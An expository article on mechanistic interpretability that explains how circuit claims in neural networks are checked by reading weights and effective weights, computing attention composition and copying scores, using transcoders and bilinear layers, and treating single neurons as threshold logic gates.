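# Checking claimed neural network circuits by reading their weights and logic gates

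## What a circuit claim says and what its weights can show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of this work consists of circuit claims, which are claims that certain parts of a network, joined by certain weights, carry out a certain computation. In a well-known early example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claimed that some neurons in an image classifier detect curved lines, and that the network builds these curve detectors from simpler detectors in earlier layers.

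Researchers test such claims in two ways. In a structural test, they check whether the network's weights and biases, the numbers set by training, could carry out the claimed computation. In a causal intervention, they change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output.

Networks that behave identically can work differently inside, so their outputs alone cannot settle a circuit claim. He, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Same behavior, different mechanism*) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. In each network, they then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer. A group qualified if copying its values from one run into another switched the output to match the first run more than 90% of the time. The smallest group had two units in ten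 networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### One neuron, and a transformer

A neuron receives numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function. The commonest in the early circuits work is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

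The result a is the neuron's activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights w and the bias b stay the same. A positive weight means that the sender excites the receiver, and a negative weight that it inhibits it. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights 3 and −2 and a bias of −1. If only the first input is on, the activation is 3 − 1 = 2. If both are on, the sum is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and the neuron stays off, as it does in the two remaining cases. The two weights and the bias therefore determine the neuron's output for every possible input. It activates only when the first input is on and the second is off.

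Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer adds its output to it, so that after layer ℓ the stream is a plain sum:

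h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything that attention and MLP layers 1 to ℓ have added)

The residual stream does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one set of weights and adds its result back through another. So the net connection between an earlier and a later component, called their effective weight, is a product of weight matrices.

Attention heads move information between token positions. In each head, the query and key weight matrices determine which earlier positions the head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there and adds to the stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up.

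MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons. Each neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function and adds a multiple of its output vector back to the stream. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, so effective weights are correct only up to this factor.

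### Features, circuits and how researchers score them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Olah and colleagues' glossary defines it as a function that assigns one number to each input, usually the activation of a neuron or of a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the activation predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to it. Under this definition, nobody could establish a feature from weights alone. A neuron does not always correspond to one feature. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

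The word "circuit" also has two usages. For Olah and colleagues, a circuit is a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses larger nodes, which are whole components such as attention heads, and its edges are the interactions between them. Its circuit has 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. An arrow in this coarser kind of diagram has no number until someone computes one, so the claim as first published lacks much of what a structural test could check.

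The standard interventions are ablation and activation patching. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a kind of hidden bias. They instead used the component's average activation over similar sentences with three unrelated names.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Patching between these two runs locates the parts of the network that handle the landmark, but not the parts that handle English grammar, which the prompts share. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising, and the reverse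 is called denoising.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. On average, GPT-2 small's logit (its raw score for a possible next token) is 3.56 higher for the right name than for the wrong one, and the 26-head circuit reproduced 87% of that difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them, so either one is faithful by itself. They therefore add completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly after one removes any subset of the circuit from both. Their own circuit passed when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but failed when they searched for the worst subset, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. *Sparse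 Transformer* (2026) uses "completeness" for a different quantity, the fraction of performance that remains after one deletes the circuit from the model, which is ideally zero.

### The parts of a circuit claim

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) spells out every part of a circuit claim. It studies small transformers trained on Python code with most weights forced to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The claimed circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark (a "quote detector") and another is positive on the double mark and negative on the single one (a "quote type classifier"). An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector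 to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

**What each node represents.** If the detector responds to either mark, each mark must excite it. A zero or negative net weight from the single mark would refute the label, unless another route made up for it. This check is unusually clear because the neuron takes its input directly from tokens, whose identities are known. Deeper in a network, a neuron's inputs come from other neurons, so interpreting its weights depends on having labeled those neurons correctly.

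The claim requires an edge from the detector to the head's key and another from the classifier to the head's value. A weight of zero on either edge would refute it. Almost no weights in an ordinary dense model are exactly zero, so the claim has to be that these edges are large compared with others, and an edge of typical size counts against it. Even without a direct edge, two components could still be connected through a third.

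**Signs and sizes.** The two marks must push the classifier in opposite directions. If both weights were positive, the head would copy a value of the same sign for either mark, and the circuit as described could not choose between them. Sizes matter because of the bias, so a diagram with the correct arrows and signs can still be wrong about what the circuit computes. In the two-input neuron above, changing the bias from −1 to −4 leaves the signs of both weights unchanged, but the neuron can then never activate because the largest sum it can receive is 3.

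The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9. The claim therefore implies that the other 32 make no important difference on this task. A large weight on an omitted edge would cast doubt on that, and would refute it if the sender is active on the same inputs and nothing cancels its effect. Checking whether the sender is active generally requires running the model. Gao and colleagues ran an equivalent test by ablation. The circuit kept its performance with everything else frozen at average values, and deleting the circuit from the model did severe damage. They are still optimistic that one could understand the circuit without any task data, because its components have so few edges in total.

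A claim that passes all of these checks describes something the network can do, but the checks don't show whether the network relies on it.

### The seven arguments for curve detectors

*Zoom In* remains a useful model of how to combine different kinds of evidence for a single claim. The claim is about a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the neurons cover the full range of orientations. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and stress that none of the arguments is specific to curves.

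Four rest on behaviour:

1. *Feature visualisation.* Starting from an image and adjusting it to raise the neuron's activation reliably produces curves. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, which excludes mere correlation.
2. *Dataset examples.* The photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain imperfect or tilted ones.
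3. *Synthetic examples.* Drawn curves activate the neuron only near its orientation, across various curvatures and backgrounds. Straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. *Joint tuning.* As one rotates an image, the neuron's activation falls and that of its neighbour in the family rises.

All four treat the neuron as a black box that turns images into a number. They would come out the same if the network computed that number in some entirely different way. The remaining three rest on the circuit:

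5. *How the network builds the feature.* The incoming weights amount to a procedure for detecting curves, with excitation from earlier detectors of similar orientation and inhibition from opposed ones.
6. *How later neurons use it.* The neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to things like circles and spirals, and they use the curve detectors in the way one would expect.
7. *Whether one can rebuild it.* Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand according to their understanding, and the result behaved much like the original.

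The circuit arguments can reveal an error that the behavioural ones might miss. If the neuron really responded to some texture that is common on curved objects, it might still do well with photographs, and a limited set of drawings might not expose the error, but one would expect large positive weights from texture neurons. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of activation. They add that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they accept that all seven arguments together do not rule out some other, rare stimulus that activates the neuron.

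Circuit arguments also remain easy to apply to a neuron that detects dog heads, whereas making synthetic examples for it requires a 3D model of a dog.

### What could happen and what mattered

Weights are the same for every input, so a correct reading of them also applies to inputs that nobody has tried. Olah and colleagues point out that for small enough circuits, statements about behaviour become questions of mathematics. But reading the weights shows only what the network could compute, since even a connection with a large weight contributes nothing if the neuron it comes from never activates.

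Interventions, by contrast, establish what made a difference, but only on the inputs tested. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching always relies on a chosen set of prompts and supports no conclusion about behaviour outside it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 circuit for identifying indirect objects, found on prompts with two people, had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three. Because the first score is already poor, this is better evidence that scores depend on the prompts than that a good circuit failed on new prompts. An intervention can also mislead because changing an internal value can produce the predicted output by a path that the unmodified model does not use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates this with a constructed example.

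Most published circuits have more of one kind of evidence than the other. Wang and colleagues found their circuit mainly by patching. They also checked the weights of the heads that copy the name to the output, by multiplying the residual stream at each name by the head's value and output matrices and converting the result to word scores. The same name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They didn't have time to do the corresponding weight analysis for the circuit's induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and they list it among the missing validations.

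The field's vocabulary does not settle what a circuit's weights can show. Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" requires causal evidence, while a broader sense covers any study of a model's internals. Yet Olah, who coined "mechanistic interpretability", originally aimed to understand neurons in terms of their weights.

Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. Testing such a prediction combines reading the weights with intervening on the network. If the edited network does something else, the reading was wrong or incomplete, but a correct prediction is confirmed only for the inputs tested.

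## Computing the weight that connects two components

Anyone who wants to test or edit a connection needs to know its weight. In an image classifier such as InceptionV1, this is usually an entry in a weight matrix, because each neuron takes its input directly from the neurons before it. A transformer has no such entry for the connection between two components, so one has to calculate an effective weight.

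The earlier component, or sender, adds its output vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. The later component, or receiver, has an input vector and takes its dot product with the stream, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Because the stream is a plain sum, the sender contributes this much to the receiver's input:

(sender's activation) × (sender's output vector · receiver's input vector)

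The dot product on the right is the effective weight. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the sender's output vector is (2, 0, −1). Receiver A has the input vector (0.5, 3, 1), which gives an effective weight of 2×0.5 + 0×3 − 1×1 = 0. Receiver B has the input vector (1, 0, −1), which gives 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 3. The sender has no direct effect on A, although A's input vector is more than twice as long as B's. A vector's length alone therefore does not determine whether two components are connected.

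The individual entries of these vectors are not very informative either. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. The rotation would change every entry but preserve every dot product.

The effective weights between two whole layers form a matrix, which is the later layer's input weights multiplied by the earlier layer's output weights. Elhage and colleagues call these "virtual weights". They exist between any two layers, however far apart, because whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and suggest that these neurons delete information to free up space. So a large effective weight between distant layers could have no effect if a component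 in between removes the signal.

Weight readings are most reliable at the two ends of the model, where one side of the connection is a known token. The embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final stream into logits. For a neuron in the first layer, multiplying its input vector by W_E gives the direct effect of every token on that neuron. For a neuron in the last layer, multiplying W_U by its output vector gives its direct effect on every possible next token. The product W_U W_E, which bypasses all layers, tends to capture common word pairs that no general rule of grammar predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

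### Attention heads

An attention head has query, key, value and output matrices, but they affect the rest of the model only in pairs. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply them into two products:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K (where the head attends)

W_OV = W_O W_V (what it moves from there)

The score for attending from position i to an earlier position j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where x_i is the stream at position i. A softmax turns the scores for all the earlier positions into fractions A_ij that add up to 1. The head then adds the sum of A_ij W_OV x_j over all j to the stream at position i. If one records the attention fractions and holds them fixed, everything else a head does is linear.

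In a model with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs, one can extend both products to tokens. The matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E contains a score for every pair of a current token and an earlier token. W_U W_OV W_E contains the amount by which attending to each earlier token raises the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues mostly looked at the largest ones. Attention scores are not comparable between different current tokens, and an entry near zero may only mean that another head already performs the same function.

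We can also use these matrices to predict a specific kind of mistake. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". To do this, both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". But the attention score depends only on the current and the earlier token, while the effect on the logits depends only on the earlier and the next token. Since no entry in either matrix depends on all three tokens, the head must also raise the logits of "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at".

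Elhage and colleagues report that they often see such errors in the weights of their one-layer models, though they describe their published examples as slightly cherry-picked. They did not measure how much the errors worsen the model's predictions. A higher logit also doesn't mean that the model will write "keep in bay", since other parts of the model can lower that logit. For example, the direct path W_U W_E could lower the logit for "bay" after "in", regardless of what came before.

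### Scores for copying and composition

Nobody can read billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for single numbers that summarise a head. Copying is the easiest behaviour to summarise, because a head that copies raises the logit of the token it attends to. To measure copying, they use the eigenvalues of M = W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, the tokens in the combination raise their own logits as a group. A simple copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and about 0 for a random matrix, whose positive and negative eigenvalues balance.

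In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues that indicated significant copying, which agreed with inspection of the largest entries. Computing the eigenvalues also takes little compute. AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can reorder the product and work with a 64 × 64 matrix, the size of the head, instead of a 50,000 × 50,000 one.

Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and M has the rows (4, −3) and (2, −1), where each column gives the effects of attending to one token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. But attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The head still copies on average, because attending to the first token raises that token's logit by 4. Checking tokens one at a time avoids this problem, as Wang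 and colleagues did when they counted how often a name was among the top five words that a head promoted.

A second score measures whether one head feeds another. The output of an earlier head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the K-composition score is

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ × ‖W_OV¹‖)

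where the superscripts number the heads and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For Q-composition one transposes W_QK², and for V-composition one replaces it with W_OV². Dividing by the two norms removes the effect of sheer size, much as one would divide a dot product by the lengths of the vectors. Even random matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Most heads in the trained model scored far below this baseline.

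The original article reported that in a two-layer model, one first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token, fed the keys of several second-layer heads. This makes those heads induction heads, because their keys then contain information about the preceding token, which they can match against the current one. The article reported no other significant composition, but that was wrong because of a software bug. The code had used the reordering trick to compute Frobenius norms, which doesn't work because AB and BA can have different norms. The corrected scores kept the main connection but showed more composition elsewhere, and two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

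The composition score gives the size of a connection but not its sign. For induction, the connection must also favour matching tokens, and the head must then copy what it finds. Both the relevant attention product and the OV product should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the extreme positive end on both. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, so they considered whether this result was circular. But a connection can be strong without being positive, so the theory could have failed this test.

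Small scores do not show that composition is unimportant either, because many weak connections can add up, and the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues therefore ablated all V-composition at once and found that it contributed little in this model.

### Learned features

Multiplying weights works for attention heads because they are linear once the attention pattern is fixed. It doesn't work across the nonlinear function in an MLP layer, and the neurons there often represent several features at once. To separate these features, researchers replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, which is trained to produce the same output from the same input. A transcoder has many more units than the residual stream has dimensions, but only a few are active at a time. Each unit tends to respond to something narrower than a neuron does, so researchers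 treat it as a feature.

A transcoder feature takes its input from the stream through an encoder vector and adds its output through a decoder vector. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one on the same token as

(earlier feature's activation) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

This has the same form as the formula for neurons. Only the first factor changes with the input. A path through an attention head works the same way, but the head's OV product goes between the two vectors and the attention fraction is an extra factor.

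Cross-layer transcoders give each feature a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train them on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. To find the effective weight from feature s to feature t, they add up the decoder vectors of s for all the layers between the two features and take the dot product with the encoder vector of t. They use these weights to build what they call a global concept circuit, whose nodes are features such as "wheels" or "fur texture". To extract a readable part of the circuit for one class of images, they start from the most active features in the last layer and repeatedly add the earlier features most strongly connected to them.

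These weights all belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the model. A reader can interpret them correctly and still be wrong about the model where the approximation is poor.

### Layers whose weights decompose exactly

Another option is to change the model so that no approximation is needed. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study MLP layers without the usual nonlinear function. Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

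g(x) = (w · x)(v · x)

The output in any chosen direction is then a sum over pairs of inputs, xᵀQx, where the matrix Q comes straight from the weights. One can always make Q symmetric without changing the output, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with real eigenvalues. In terms of these,

output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

This equation is exact for every input, and deriving it takes no data.

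The simplest case is a unit that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the equation becomes x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The two terms cancel if only one input is on, and the second term is zero if both are on.

Pearce and colleagues found almost the same structure in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. One feature in it is active on negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its two dominant eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone excites both eigenvectors about equally and has little effect, but together with a negation it mainly excites the one with the positive eigenvalue. These two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 at high activations. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit, but low-rank structure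 was common in the three language models they tested. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to predict the activation with a correlation above 0.75.

Pearce and colleagues also tried the method on a puzzle with a known answer, which was to work out how a classifier labels handwritten digits. The classifier answers "true" if the image resembles one particular "1" or the photographic negative of that "1". Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and found a single large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target digit. One eigenvector covers both conditions because squaring removes the sign. They did not solve the puzzle for the original network because their method does not apply to it.

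Bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than the gated layers common in current language models. The method is limited more by its need for a meaningful output direction to start from. In a shallow model, this can be a class or a token. In a deeper one, Pearce and colleagues take it from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into a small number of active features, which makes the method depend on data again. The equation also covers only one layer and leaves out the normalisation and attention between that layer and the next.

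### Neurons that act through normalisation

Layer normalisation divides the stream by the standard deviation of its entries, and effective weights leave out this scaling factor. On a given input, the factor is the same for all paths through the same normalisation, so leaving it out does not change the ranking of the senders to one receiver. However, it makes paths through different layers hard to compare. Effective weights also omit any influence a component has on the model by changing the factor itself.

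A neuron can make a model less confident without favouring either of two tokens. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and normalisation is simplified to dividing the stream by its length. The logit of one token equals the first entry of the normalised stream, the logit of the other equals minus that entry, and the second entry affects neither. A stream of (6, 0) becomes (1, 0), so the logits are 1 and −1 and the first token has a probability of 88%. A neuron then adds (0, 8). Its effective weight to both tokens is zero, but the stream is now (6, 8), which has length 10, so the logits shrink to 0.6 and −0.6 and the first token's probability drops to 77%.

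Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that real models contain such neurons, which earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, they looked for neurons with long output vectors and almost no token-specific effect on the logits. This combination suggests that the neurons have some other effect, because training penalises large weights and a long vector that did nothing should have shrunk.

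Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits, even though the unembedding matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits and so has enough outputs for every direction to matter. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these dozen or so directions.

To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated six entropy neurons and 100 random ones by setting each to its average activation, first with normalisation working as usual and then with the dividing factor held at its original value. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, it made the effect of ablation on the model's loss (its prediction error) much smaller, and for some it removed nearly all of the effect. They found entropy neurons in five families of models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

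Someone who had computed only the effective weights to the output would have dismissed these neurons as unimportant. The mismatch between their long weight vectors and small effects was a clue, but only an intervention showed what the neurons do.

Another option is to remove layer normalisation from the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all the GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03. In the new models, effective weights to the output give the exact direct effect of each component on the logits. However, the entropy neurons are inactive, so the new models differ from the originals in at least one mechanism, and a circuit found in one may not exist in the other.

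### Large weights that do nothing

A large weight has no effect while its sender is inactive, so weights alone can suggest connections that a given input never uses. *Circuit Insights* compares graphs built from weights alone with graphs built from a model's activity on a particular input. Its main example is a feature that responds to forms of the word "all" in layer 20 of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B.

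On the prompt "The team completed all", both graphs included the same two strong connections from earlier features. One of those features, in layer 18, also responds to "all". Golimblevskaia and colleagues take this agreement as support for their assumption that unusually large weights tend to matter across contexts, though the evidence comes from one feature and one prompt.

According to the weights, the tokens with the strongest direct connections to the layer-20 feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". These look random, and none of them activates the feature when given to the model as input. In the graph for the actual prompt, the largest contributor was the token "all", at 8.91, followed by the layer-18 feature at 8.03. The input-based graph can include routes through attention heads that a direct dot product leaves out, so the two graphs do not measure quite the same thing. For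 the layer-18 feature, the token weights were correct. Its top tokens included "All", "all" and "ALL", and the token "all" contributed 60.67 on the prompt, about seven times as much as any other contributor.

So the same calculation gave a good answer for one feature and nonsense for another, and nothing about the top-ranked weights themselves marked the second answer as nonsense. The method that Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose, WeightLens, therefore adds a check:

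1. It multiplies a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings and keeps the tokens whose weights stand out. The cutoff is 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the average, depending on the model.
2. It finds the earlier features with outlying connections, here with a cutoff of 3, and adds the tokens that describe those features.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards those that do not activate the feature.

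The third step no longer consists of reading weights, but it needs only single tokens, not a dataset. After this step, 58.8% of features had a description in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most features without a description appear to depend on context.

The check can also throw out a real connection. A layer-3 feature in Gemma responds to Python code for drawing plots, and a layer-2 feature that responds to "plots" and "plotted" has a strong weight to it. The connection makes sense, but WeightLens drops it because neither word activates the layer-3 feature on its own. It does keep the token "receptor", which activates the feature but has nothing to do with plotting.

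Chen and colleagues account for inactive senders by multiplying each effective weight by how often the two features are active together in the data. To see whether this helps, they chose ten features per class by different criteria, ablated them by setting them to their averages, and measured accuracy on 50 classes of photographs. They tested CLIP, which learned from images with captions, DINO, which learned from images without labels, and a third model, which learned from labelled images.

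| Features ablated | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by weight alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by weight × joint activity | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The weights alone are informative, since removing the features they pick out hurts more than removing random ones. Combining the weights with joint activity works much better in CLIP and the supervised model, and somewhat better in DINO. Part of that advantage is built in, because ablating a rarely active feature can hardly change anything. But joint activity alone did no better than the weights alone, so the combined score doesn't just measure how often features are active.

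However, the graph now depends on the images used to measure joint activity, although Chen and colleagues still describe it as independent of the input. Golimblevskaia and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method from Ameisen and colleagues, which also adjusts weights by joint activity. The adjusted weights often differ greatly from the original ones and change with the dataset.

Discarding weights from inactive senders can also hide the shortcuts an auditor is looking for, which are cues that a classifier relies on although they have no real connection to the class. Chen and colleagues search for shortcuts by looking for features with a large weight to a class but little joint activity on images of that class. They found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had also identified. However, they had also treated a large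 weight with little joint activity as a sign of a meaningless connection. The two calculations use different sets of images, which reduces the conflict, but a match with earlier findings on two classes is weak evidence that the method can tell shortcuts from noise.

Chen and colleagues got their clearest practical result from graphs built for particular inputs. CLIP's accuracy on photographs of waterbirds on land was 48%, because the classifier relied on the background. Ablating the features found only in the land graph or only in the water graph raised it to 71%, but lowered accuracy on landbirds on land from 98% to 95%. They acknowledge that the global graphs do not fully capture causal relations, and that transcoders reflect attention only indirectly.

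### What to compare a weight with

An effective weight depends on both the directions and the lengths of two vectors. Dividing it by the product of the lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The weight of 3 in the example at the start corresponds to a cosine of 0.95. In three dimensions this is not decisive, because about one random pair of vectors in twenty has a cosine of at least 0.95 in absolute value.

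The cosine of two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√n, which is about 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. A cosine of 0.3 would be unremarkable in three dimensions, but in GPT-2 small it is about eight times the size expected by chance.

Comparing many components also makes it more likely that some weights will be large by chance. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072. If all their output vectors were random, about eight of them would still have a cosine with a given receiver above 0.11 in absolute value, three times the typical size. Similarly, if the weights in WeightLens followed a normal distribution, its cutoff of 3 standard deviations would admit about 22 features by chance from every earlier layer of a transcoder with 16,000 features. Without the third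 step, an inherited description could consist largely of these chance matches.

Random vectors are also too lenient a standard, because trained vectors do not spread evenly over the available dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of those dimensions. Two sets of vectors confined to the same 50 dimensions would have a typical cosine of 0.14 by chance, four times the figure for the full space. Better standards are the other weights into the same receiver, which the WeightLens cutoffs use, or the weights between components with no plausible connection.

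Even a weight much larger than all the others can be an interference weight, which exists only because features overlap. For example, one feature in layer 21 of Gemma responds to insects that live on plants, especially their larvae, yet one of its strongest connections comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to tell such connections from real ones by weights alone in the middle layers, where most features depend on context.

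## Reading a single neuron as a logic gate

An effective weight describes one connection, but the function a neuron computes depends on all its incoming weights and its bias. In simple cases, the neuron acts as a logic gate such as AND or OR. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or stays silent. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fire together, unless an inhibitory input is active. They proved that a logical expression can describe any loop-free network of these units. Conversely, one can build a network for any expression that is false when all its inputs are silent.

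This condition rules out a plain NOT, because a unit without active inputs never fires. Modern neurons can compute NOT because a positive bias can switch them on by itself. A negative weight in a modern neuron raises the excitation needed to fire, rather than blocking firing outright. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks with either kind of inhibition can compute the same logical expressions, though sometimes with different wiring.

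### The inequalities for each gate

A threshold gate is on (1) if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b > 0 and off (0) otherwise. To find weights and a bias that give a particular gate, one writes out this sum for every combination of inputs and requires it to be positive where the gate should be on and zero or negative elsewhere.

| Gate | Conditions |
|---|---|
| NOT x₁ | b > 0 and w₁ + b ≤ 0 |
| x₁ AND x₂ | b ≤ 0, w₁ + b ≤ 0, w₂ + b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 |
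| x₁ OR x₂ | b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 |
| At least k of n inputs, all with weight w > 0 | (k − 1)w + b ≤ 0 and kw + b > 0 |

The last row gives AND when k = n and OR when k = 1. If the weights are positive but unequal, the k smallest weights together must be enough to switch the neuron on, and the k − 1 largest together must not be enough.

A neuron with two weights of 1 computes AND if its bias is −1.5, because it turns on only when both inputs are on. With a bias of −0.5, one input is enough, so it computes OR. Any positive bias keeps it on permanently, and a bias of −2 or less keeps it off. A diagram that shows the two weights but not the bias therefore doesn't show which of these four functions the neuron computes.

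### Why one neuron cannot compute XOR

Two inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. A single threshold neuron can compute 14 of them. These are always on, always off, each input by itself, the negation of each input, and AND and OR with any choice of inputs negated. The exceptions are XOR, which is on if exactly one input is on, and the negation of XOR. For XOR, the weights would have to satisfy

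b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0, w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the two outer ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out the negation.

As the number of inputs grows, a single neuron can compute a much smaller share of the possible functions. The OEIS entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* lists 104 threshold functions of three inputs, out of 256 possible functions, and 1,882 of four inputs, out of 65,536. We can therefore reject some gate claims without looking at any weights, such as a claim that one threshold neuron computes XOR directly from two on/off inputs.

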